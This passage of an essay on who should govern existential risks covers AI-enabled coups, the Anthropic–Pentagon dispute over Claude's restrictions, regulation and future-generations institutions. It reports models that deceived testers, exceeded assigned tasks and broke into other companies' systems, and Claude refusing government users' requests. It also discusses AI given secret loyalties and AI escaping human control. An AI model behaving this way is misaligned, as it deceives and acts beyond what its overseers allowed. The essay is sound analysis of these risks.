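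Bostrom concedes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also accepts that building a surveillance system and keeping it in reserve would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He argues only that vulnerability to new technology is one reason to build such a system, and that people must weigh it against other reasons. He doesn't conclude that the world should build one.

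Bostrom disagrees with critics who would wait for a specific danger to appear before building a surveillance system. The system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a more oppressive one during a crisis. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use the system, but nobody has shown that this requirement would survive a government determined to remove it.

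Bostrom's more modest proposals are easier to defend. They include background checks for staff in some laboratories, closer tracking of dangerous materials and better protection for whistleblowers. He warns that these would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily. But they would be useful even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, and a measure such as a register of DNA orders would not be enough for a dictator to control a country.

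### How AI could help a few people seize power

Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Bostrom notes that the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear attack. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, whereas an army of obedient machines would not have refused.

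In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), the AI researcher describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. Plotters could use AI to take control of existing armed forces, or a private group could build its own. Elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on their power. Someone might also give an AI system a secret loyalty during its development, so that it appeared to serve the state but obeyed one person. Weakening governments would not remove this threat, because a company could build such a system too.

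AI-enabled coups are still a forecast, and plotters would need AI they could trust with tasks that people now do. In a discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a human coup would make it much easier for AI with its own aims to seize power, because the plotters would have to hand power to their machines and could not easily use other people to control them. Reliably obedient machines would reduce that danger but would be more useful to a dictator. Making AI safe therefore requires someone to decide whose orders it should refuse, as well as making it obedient.

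### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American government and Anthropic have been fighting over a version of this question. Anthropic's contracts with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, barred the military from using Anthropic's model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted Anthropic to relax these terms. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases and that it could not do some tasks safely.

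The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the two sides may still have disagreed about what counts in practice as "autonomous" or "surveillance". Anthropic said the department's proposed compromise included wording that would let the department ignore the safeguards at will.

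In February and March 2026, the US government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record supporting these measures "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that she found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful security threat and that the label was "unlawful retaliation". According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

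On 25 September an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a parallel case about a label applied under a 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that the president and the secretary must balance the risks, and that the department had acted because of a contract term, not because Anthropic favoured regulating AI. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

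The government has a reasonable case for controlling its own military tools. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology the armed forces depend on. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a model that refuses a task during an operation could lead to deaths. But the government could solve that problem by choosing another supplier. Banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic goes much further, and could discourage other companies from refusing government demands.

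Company restrictions are also a weak defence against tyranny, because a government can turn to a supplier with fewer restrictions and companies can change their minds. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A law against the most dangerous uses would bind every supplier and agency, and voters could hold legislators accountable for it.

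### States have also dismantled weapons

States have given up many weapons of mass destruction, which critics overlook when they say that states create the worst dangers. States have cut the number of nuclear warheads in the world by more than four-fifths since 1986, and South Africa eliminated its nuclear arsenal. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. International inspectors verified their destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023.

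These inspections had limits. Investigators found that Syria's air force kept using chemical weapons after the country joined the convention in 2013. Still, dozens of governments let foreigners inspect military sites, which the game suggests they must do to avoid a race. Chemical disarmament was easier than nuclear disarmament because many armed forces already doubted the military value of chemical weapons. Bostrom points out that decades of effort have produced only limited nuclear disarmament, even though everyone accepted that the danger was real.

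States have helped to keep nuclear and biological weapons from others, which counts more in their favour than being the only ones to have dismantled such weapons on a large scale, partly because only states had large stocks to dismantle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom writes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear one. Weaker states might build fewer weapons, but they would also be worse at stopping such groups.

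Governments are less clearly a source of risk from AI than from nuclear weapons. Chatham House notes that private companies make the most important decisions about AI development outside China's state-directed laboratories. Governments can still speed up the race by shielding companies from regulation or buying AI for their armed forces. They would also find it harder to disarm than with nuclear or chemical weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and watch workers destroy nerve gas, but a state that deleted a dangerous model in front of them could keep a copy on a pocket-sized drive. An agreement would probably have to limit the advanced chips and large data centres needed to train such models, because these are much harder to copy or hide.

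## Who would manage these risks better than governments?

Private companies already make most of the important decisions about AI outside China, so they are the obvious alternative. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the economics writer Tabarrok (2024) argues that giving governments more control over AI would increase the danger. Like other critics, he expects governments to neglect harm to foreigners and future people. He also says they gain from military AI and from protecting organised groups such as copyright holders. He therefore expects regulation to hold back useful products while military AI advances quickly.

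He also warns that a successful campaign can backfire. American environmentalists won a law in 1970 that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Tabarrok says it now obstructs solar and wind farms, while oil and gas projects have exemptions.

### The reply to Tabarrok

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered that people who want AI regulation already know it often fails, but support it because they think a world without it is "even more doomed". He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die otherwise.

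The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that strict regulation might itself cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that regulation halves the existing risk but adds 10 percentage points of new risk. Someone who puts the existing risk at 80 per cent would expect the total to fall to 50 per cent, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent would expect a rise to 15 per cent. In this example, regulation reduces the total risk only if the existing risk is above 20 per cent.

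Kokotajlo replied that he wanted only certain kinds of new regulation. At a minimum, he would make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they expect those systems to behave as intended. At most, he would move all research on artificial general intelligence into one United Nations project, where member countries would vote on each major training run. Ngo's objection applies to the UN project, which would concentrate a great deal of power, but hardly to public reporting, which gives officials little new power to abuse.

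On another forum, a commenter told Tabarrok that he had shown only that governments regulate badly by default. The commenter said that to show that campaigning for a specific rule does harm, Tabarrok would need evidence that AI rules are more likely to resemble the 1970 law than successes such as the ban on CFCs. Another commenter argued that a government can restrict companies without expanding its military projects, and that slower commercial research would slow military AI too. Tabarrok accepted that campaigners can pursue narrow policies, but thought that public fear of AI would also help people who wanted bad policies.

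### Do share prices make companies careful?

One critic asked why anyone would entrust existential risk to firms that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that the price of an asset reflects its future returns. A farmer about to retire has a reason to look after the soil, because exhausted land sells for less, while a politician about to leave office has no similar asset to sell.

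A farmer has a financial reason to protect the soil he owns, because ruining it would lower the price of his farm. This is a good answer to the charge that firms ignore the future, but it doesn't cover harm to other people's property. If pesticide from his fields poisons somebody else's river, the price of the farm does not fall unless he has to pay for the damage. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who own no part of the company that caused it.

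Lawsuits can make a company pay only up to what it is worth, and limited liability protects its shareholders from losing more than they invested. The company's expected loss is therefore at most:

chance of disaster × the smaller of the harm and the company's value

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would gain from taking the risk if it expected to earn more than $10 billion from it.

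A selfish government would have more at stake than the company. If the harm fell equally on everyone in the world, Americans would bear about 4 per cent of it, an expected loss of $40 billion. American officials would have to ignore three-quarters of their own citizens' losses before they had as little reason for caution as the company.

Executives and shareholders would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason for caution that share prices don't reflect. But an executive who believes a rival will build the same system anyway may see little benefit in holding back. Pension funds that own shares in thousands of companies would lose far more in an extinction than the value of one AI company, but each fund owns too little of that company to control it.

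### How well did companies govern themselves in 2026?

In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that tests had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Cancelling the model was a real sacrifice. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

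The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but it was not a hard test. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them, so caution also made commercial sense. OpenAI was under close scrutiny after its models had broken into another company, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that served its customers well but put everyone else at risk.

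Anthropic's record is mixed. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

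Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. It let them publish their criticism without redactions, which counts in its favour. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company shared much more of its data, but then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers go faster. This may be true, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement without seeing the reasons for it.

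The redactions matter because the company and its evaluators did not fully agree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive had called for a slowdown.

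Working with outside evaluators can still help a company find problems it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three. It found another set of transcripts, and a fourth break-in, only while collecting material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

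Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors cannot cleanly verify a company's claim that its AI system won't try to escape human control, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether it might. Government inspectors would have the same difficulty even with better access, but they could demand evidence that a company would rather keep private.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strong filters against biological weapons and support for California's safety law. He argues that a company has to be at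 the frontier to raise the industry's standards. That strategy gives Anthropic a reason to keep up with its rivals even when it thinks everyone should go slower. The companies could agree to slow down together, but without a government's permission such an agreement might break competition law.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a compromise in which private bodies regulate AI companies and a government commission regulates the private bodies. It would work as follows:

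1. The commission licenses several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. An AI developer may choose one of them, which sets safety standards and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer gains protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits for wrongful harm, when somebody else misuses its model.
4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards, and it cannot use the protection to excuse recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

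The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped during an internal test and attacked another company, that company could still sue the developer.

Ball prefers several private bodies to one agency because they could try different methods, and because lobbyists would have no single regulator to capture. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good agency. The office that enforces American export controls on AI chips lacks money and modern computers, although both parties support its work. Private bodies could raise money from philanthropists.

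If certifiers compete, developers may choose the most lenient one. Ball's answer is to let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove legal protection from every developer it had certified. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier that also approved careless ones.

This threat may be too weak. Suppose a strict certifier would delay a new model by three months and cost its developer $500 million, while a lenient one would cause no delay. If losing legal protection would cost the developer $2 billion, it would save money by choosing the strict certifier only if the lenient one raised its chance of losing protection by more than 25 percentage points. The commission might also hesitate to punish a certifier that most of the industry used. If the commission acted only after a disaster, it would be too late to prevent an existential one.

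Governments could improve the scheme by inspecting the certifiers' work before anything goes wrong, which Ball's periodic audits would let them do. He also suggests limiting the protection to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then have more to lose from a large disaster.

### Could insurers price the risk?

A government could instead make AI companies buy insurance against the harm they might cause. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. American nuclear operators already have to buy private insurance for each site and share the cost of any accident too large for that insurance to cover. Together, these two sources provide about $16 billion.

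Compulsory insurance would restrain small companies the most. An uninsured company can't lose more than it is worth, so a company worth $1 billion that takes a 1 per cent chance of causing a much larger disaster has an expected loss of only $10 million. If it has to buy $50 billion of cover, a fair premium is $500 million. A company worth $1 trillion that takes the same risk already has an expected loss of $10 billion, so the same premium would increase its costs from the risk by only 5 per cent.

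No insurer could pay for $100 trillion of harm, which is nearly a year's output of the world economy. Nobody would be left to claim after human extinction, so that risk would add nothing to the premium. Insurers also need to know roughly how likely a loss is. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left American vaccine makers, day-care providers and even some towns unable to find affordable insurance.

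The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a company's AI project has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 10 per cent chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the danger. If a court would add $10 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the company's expected extra payment is $1 billion, the same as the expected harm from the disaster. This could work only for dangers that give a warning first, and judges would have to estimate a risk on which experts disagree.

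### Making society harder to break

All these schemes try to make developers more careful. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means limiting the damage when prevention fails, for example by repairing software quickly, detecting new pathogens early and keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack.

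The main advantage of better public health is that it doesn't depend on controlling every AI model. Suppose safeguards on models halve the chance that an attacker gets useful help, and better public health halves the chance that the attack then starts a pandemic. Together they cut the risk by three-quarters. If someone publishes a similar model without safeguards, better public health still halves the risk.

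Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what the models can do, which would give institutions time to adapt. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their argument is weakest if it does, because a superintelligent system could look for ways around defences faster than people could build new ones.

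Resilience isn't an alternative to government either, since many of these defences, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, are public goods.

### The case for an international halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, no audit or insurance policy would help, and a country that stopped development alone could not protect its people if another continued. They want governments to ban further development everywhere, monitor the advanced chips it requires and, as a last resort, use force against a state that refuses to stop.

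They have little faith in how governments now behave. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to the book, describes officials who assume that engineers will solve the problem and engineers who assume that officials will. They also doubt that a joint international project to build the technology, like Kokotajlo's, would be enough. Governments are still their last hope, because only a government can close a data centre in another country or promise a rival state that data centres at home will stay closed.

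A halt to AI development might need less technical skill than ordinary regulation, because officials would not have to judge whether each model was safe. The economist John Cochrane opposes preemptive AI rules and would rely on competition, the rule of law and stronger democratic institutions. In *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a commenter agrees that governments would regulate AI badly and therefore favours an international pause. Kokotajlo adds that companies would find it harder to bend a simple ban than a complicated rule.

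But a halt needs far more political will and trust between rivals. Ball sees no current path to global governance of AI and asks how anyone could enforce it without worldwide surveillance. Monitoring chip factories and large data centres would be less intrusive than watching every user, but it would become less effective if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

Delaying advanced AI could also mean that people die whom it would have saved. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett pointed out that about 0.7 per cent of the world's people die each year. Even if advanced AI could have prevented all those deaths, a one-year pause would be worthwhile for people alive today if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo thought that a pause at the right moment would make a good outcome at least 10 points more likely.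 Barnett doubted the explanations he had heard of how a pause would make AI safer. A ten-year pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by roughly 7 points, which is much harder to achieve for anyone who puts the whole risk near 10 per cent.

### What would still need a state?

| Alternative | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|
| Company self-governance | Nothing, unless companies want to slow down together |
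| Lawsuits for damages | Run the courts and collect the money |
| Licensed private regulators | License and inspect them, and revoke licences |
| Compulsory insurance | Require it and set the minimum cover |
| Resilience | Pay for defences that benefit everyone |
| International halt | Agree with other states, inspect and enforce |

Self-governance is the only option that could work without a state, and the only one a company can abandon whenever it chooses. The other options would give officials different amounts of discretion. A commission that licenses five certifiers makes fewer technical decisions than an agency that tests every model, so it needs fewer experts. But the industry would have just as much reason to influence who sat on the commission.

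## Do institutions created to protect future generations work?

Most alternatives to government regulation still need a state to run or enforce them, so some reformers would rather change how states make decisions. Since the 1990s, several countries have set up institutions for future generations, public bodies whose formal task is to represent or protect people not yet born. Some of these bodies have improved environmental and social policy, but there is no clear case of one changing policy on an existential risk.

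### Four proposals

John and MacAskill recommend three reforms that they think governments could adopt now, and a fourth for the coming decades or centuries.

| Proposal | Cause of short-termism it targets | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Government research institutes | Ignorance about the future and about what policies do | Publish reports |
| Citizens' assemblies on the future | Elections, party loyalty and fundraising | Give advice |
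| Posterity impact statements | Ignorance of a law's later effects, and the lack of any penalty for causing harm | Make legislators publish those effects |
| A legislative house for future generations | The absence of future people from politics | Block laws |

The research institutes would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies, and the legislature might have to reply. In his talk, John adds that the institutes could record which politicians supported which policies and how those policies turned out.

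A citizens' assembly would consist of 50 to 250 people, chosen by lot and paid about as much as legislators, who would advise the government for about two years. No government has created a permanent assembly of this kind. Ireland's temporary Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion and shaped the national climate plan. But Ireland may be unusual. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) includes research finding that citizens' assemblies can make climate policy more ambitious but rarely have.

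Posterity impact statements would extend the environmental assessments that many governments already require. A British bill of 2020, which never became law, would have made public bodies assess the effects of their proposals over at least 25 years. John and MacAskill want the assessments to have no time limit. Suppose a law would bring £20 million a year in benefits for 25 years and then cause £1 billion of damage in year 30. A 25-year assessment would show a gain of £500 million and miss the damage. Legislators who proposed a harmful law might face only embarrassment or have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected harm.

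The legislative house would be an upper chamber, and a bill would need both chambers' approval to become law. A lottery among eligible voters would fill most seats, and a lottery among experts in different fields would fill the rest. Members would set measurable long-term targets with the help of an independent institute and have to justify their decisions by those targets.

The members' pensions would depend on results several decades later. In one version, pensions would rise or fall with progress towards the targets. In another, the members serving then would judge their predecessors, knowing that their own successors would judge them. Read's *Guardians of the Future* proposes a similar body for Britain.

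Delayed pensions would be a weak reward for preventing unlikely catastrophes. Suppose members can lower the chance of extinction over the next thirty years by 0.1 percentage points, and each expects a pension worth $1 million. This would add only $1,000 to the expected value of each pension. If no catastrophe happens, later judges will also find it hard to tell whether the members were careful or lucky. John and MacAskill call their proposal speculative.

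### Could interest groups capture them?

The physicist Jess Riedel objected that the proposals take too little account of how people would use these bodies for their own ends. Industries could try to influence the research institutes. Assembly members would face no penalty for neglecting the future. Opponents of a building project could use a posterity impact statement to delay it for unrelated reasons, and checking the statement's forecasts might take decades.

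John answered that professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, and that frequent turnover would make corruption harder. A lottery would probably help, but associations have their own interests. For example, the microbiologists' society that criticised the American rules on risky experiments would be a poor choice to appoint the government's advisers on them.

John thinks assembly members don't need a special reward, because nearly everyone cares somewhat about the future and an assembly removes the election pressures that keep people from acting on that concern. But members chosen by lot will usually know less than members chosen for their expertise, and one critic feared that the best talkers would win the argument.

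John found the objection to impact statements the hardest to answer. He suggested that an independent body could write them, but was unsure how to prevent obstruction. Tabarrok's example of American environmental reviews supports that doubt. A smaller requirement would be safer, such as the recommendation in *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018) that the explanatory notes for each British government bill include its long-term risks.

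### Who can speak for people who do not exist?

Future people cannot instruct or remove those who claim to speak for them. Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, discusses Michael Saward's influential theory that representing people means claiming to speak for them, a claim they can accept or reject. Hyams proposes asking whether future people would accept the claim if they could.

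This test is easiest to apply to extinction, since people who come to exist would presumably be glad that someone protected their chance to live. It gives much less guidance on how much the living should sacrifice. Confident forecasts can also be used to justify terrible policies. The critical essay *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform* gives the example of twentieth-century fears of overpopulation, which inspired mass sterilisation and population control in India and China.

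Smith, in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, also questions whether an unelected office should be able to constrain a government and whether a single office can adequately represent everyone who will live later. Smith proposes more public participation as a remedy. The political theorist Dennis Thompson would instead have the living act as trustees of the democratic process, which avoids having to guess what future citizens will want.

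These objections are much stronger against a house that can block laws than against an institute that publishes reports. A legislature can ignore the institute's advice, and voters can then judge whether it was right.

### The record in five countries

*Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) describes the powers and results of four of the five bodies in this table. The fifth, the American Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), advised Congress on science and technology but had no formal duty to future generations.

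| Body | Main power | Staff and yearly budget | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner, 2001–2006 | Delay bills | Up to 4 staff, about €400,000 | Post left empty, then abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman, 2008–2011 | Suspend some official measures, go to court | 35 staff, just under €1 million | Reduced to a deputy's post |
| Wales's commissioner, since 2016 | Require public bodies to answer recommendations | 27 staff, £1.6 million | Active |
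| Finland's Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Advise parliament | 4 staff, €70,000 for research | Active |
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Advise Congress | 143 permanent staff, $22 million | Lost its funding |

**Israel.** Parliamentary committees had to give the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, reasonable time to prepare an opinion on any bill he thought important for future generations. The law, as published in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), let him decide how long he needed, so he could delay an urgent bill such as a budget. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) reports that he rarely used this power, and never formally, because he expected it to antagonise everyone. But he did threaten a delay to speed up a law on teaching disabled children in ordinary schools.

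Shoham's office launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded, including a law against air pollution. Some of these might have passed without the office. By law, parliament's speaker could dismiss a commissioner only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction, but parliament left the post vacant when Shoham's term ended in 2006, although it was legally required to appoint a successor. Members objected to the cost and to the commissioner's power to interfere in their work. One complained that an outsider had been "determining morally what is good and what is bad".

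Hungary's ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, had even stronger powers but a narrower mandate, mainly the environment. He could investigate companies, enter their property if irreversible damage was imminent, and challenge laws before the Constitutional Court. In his first 18 months, his office opened 271 investigations. It stopped a planning change in Budapest that would have increased pollution and helped strengthen nature conservation against the forestry industry.

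Only a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament could remove Sándor Fülöp, the country's commissioner for future generations. Viktor Orbán's coalition won such a majority in 2010 and placed the office under another commissioner the following year. Fülöp resigned in 2012. His successors have kept most of the formal duties but need their superior's agreement to carry them out.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales advises and monitors public bodies, which must follow the commissioner's recommendations or publish their reasons for not doing so. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The government cited the cost as well as the environment, so her influence is hard to measure. Her successor, Derek Walker, helped change policy on river pollution and health planning.

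The formal evaluation is less favourable. *No time to lose* (2025), by the Auditor General for Wales, Adrian Crompton, covers five years of work under the 2015 law that created the office. Crompton found good examples but concluded that the law "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended", according to Audit Wales. Some public bodies had given the law little or no explicit consideration. Walker's own 2025 report called cuts to preventive health care "an act of collective self-sabotage", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

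**Finland.** The government must publish a report on the future once every parliamentary term, and a committee of 17 members of parliament writes a reply. The committee also studies new technology, including AI and genetic engineering. Parliament can turn the committee's recommendations into binding resolutions, but the committee works by consensus and seldom challenges the government. Rose and Hoffmann judge that it has little direct influence on decisions. It may matter more for training future leaders, since two long-serving members later became prime minister.

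The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful. One analysis that John and MacAskill cite found that its studies of synthetic fuels helped to save about $60 billion. Even if the OTA deserved only 1 per cent of the credit, its share would be $600 million, enough to fund it for 27 years at its final budget. The new Republican majority in Congress still cut off its funding in 1995, as part of a promised cut to the legislature's own costs.

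### Do politicians abolish the strongest bodies?

Israel and Hungary suggest that politicians get rid of bodies that can obstruct them and keep those that only advise. In *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, Rose (2024) compared eight bodies and scored their formal powers out of 21. Hungary's ombudsman (19) and Israel's commissioner (15) no longer exist, but the Welsh commissioner (12) and the deputy who replaced Hungary's ombudsman (13) do.

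But weak bodies have closed too. France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations, which scored 6, lasted from 1993 to 1995, and Britain closed its Sustainable Development Commission in 2011. Rose concludes that bodies survive best when they are neither too strong nor too weak.

Eight cases are too few to establish either pattern. If four had closed at random, there would be about a 21 per cent chance that they included both bodies with power to obstruct. Hungary also makes the link between power and abolition look stronger than it is, because Orbán's coalition was rewriting the whole constitution and merged other watchdogs at the same time.

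A change of government may matter as much as a body's powers. The Hungarian, British, French and American bodies all closed or lost their independence within two years of the presidency or control of the legislature changing hands. A new majority has little reason to protect a critic that its rivals set up. Finland's committee may be safer because all the main parties have members on it and coalitions usually govern the country.

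Survival is also a poor measure of success. Malta's Guardian of Future Generations still exists, but its budget is only €70,000 a year, and in 2015 all its members resigned because they lacked the means to do their job. The Israeli commissioner probably achieved more in five years than the Maltese body has in fourteen.

Israel and Hungary each created a strong body to protect future generations, even during economic difficulties, though keeping such bodies has proved harder than creating them. Some philosophers doubt that short-sighted politicians would ever create one, which Rose calls the bootstrap objection.

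### Promises since 2024

In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which the Welsh commissioner's office helped to shape. The declaration is not legally binding, but in it they promised to take future people into account and to review their progress in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. Alemanno had already noted in *Protecting Future People's Future* that more constitutions and treaties than ever mention the future, but governments have not kept their promises to future generations.

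Since December 2024 the European Union has had its first commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef. In autumn 2025 the European Commission asked a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens to advise on a strategy for intergenerational fairness. In Germany, a parliamentary advisory council and a committee of senior officials on sustainable development have taken on "future-related matters". None of these steps gives anyone power to stop a harmful policy, and it is too early to know whether the advice will change what governments do.

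### Have they reduced existential risk?

Rose and Hoffmann describe no case in which these institutions changed policy on nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI. The institutions' mandates partly explain this. Israel's commissioner had no say over foreign and security policy, Hungary's ombudsman worked on the environment, and the Welsh government does not control Britain's nuclear weapons.

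The French council came closest to confronting its government directly. Its chairman, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in 1995 to protest President Chirac's decision to resume nuclear testing, but France carried out the tests.

The evidence that the OTA influenced policy is stronger. In 1988 it warned that the missile defence system President Reagan wanted might fail catastrophically in its first battle. But Congress was already giving the programme less money than Reagan requested, so it is hard to know how much difference the warning made. It is also unclear whether a smaller programme made nuclear war less likely. John and MacAskill credit Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a government research office, with making civil servants more willing to consider unlikely disasters such as global catastrophes, but they do not name a policy that changed as a result.

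### Risk registers and the 2022 Act

Governments can also plan for catastrophes without appointing anyone to represent future generations. Britain has published a national risk register since 2008. Officials imagine a bad but plausible version of each danger, then rate its likelihood and impact. The register makes it easier to see when a risk is being neglected, but it does not ensure good preparation, as COVID-19 showed.

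The scales also suit ordinary emergencies better than existential ones. In the 2023 edition, the highest impact rating began at about 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people could receive the same rating as one that killed everyone. Officials rated the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of attacks over two. Ord estimates a 3 per cent existential risk from engineered pandemics over a century, or about 0.15 per cent over five years, which would put it in the register's lowest band. The 2023 edition listed AI as a long-term challenge and did not rate it.

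The American Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, deals with extreme risks directly. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the federal disaster agency, FEMA, to:

- assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years;
- report to Congress within a year, and then every ten years;
- plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and test the plan in an exercise.

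RAND, a research organisation, published the first assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

The Act has some advantages over a commissioner for future generations. It gives existing agencies a standing duty, and legislators have less reason to repeal it because it gives no one the power to obstruct them. But it doesn't require the government to make a catastrophe less likely, and ten years is far too long between assessments of AI. The exercise may be more useful than the reports, given what happened to Britain's untested pandemic strategy.
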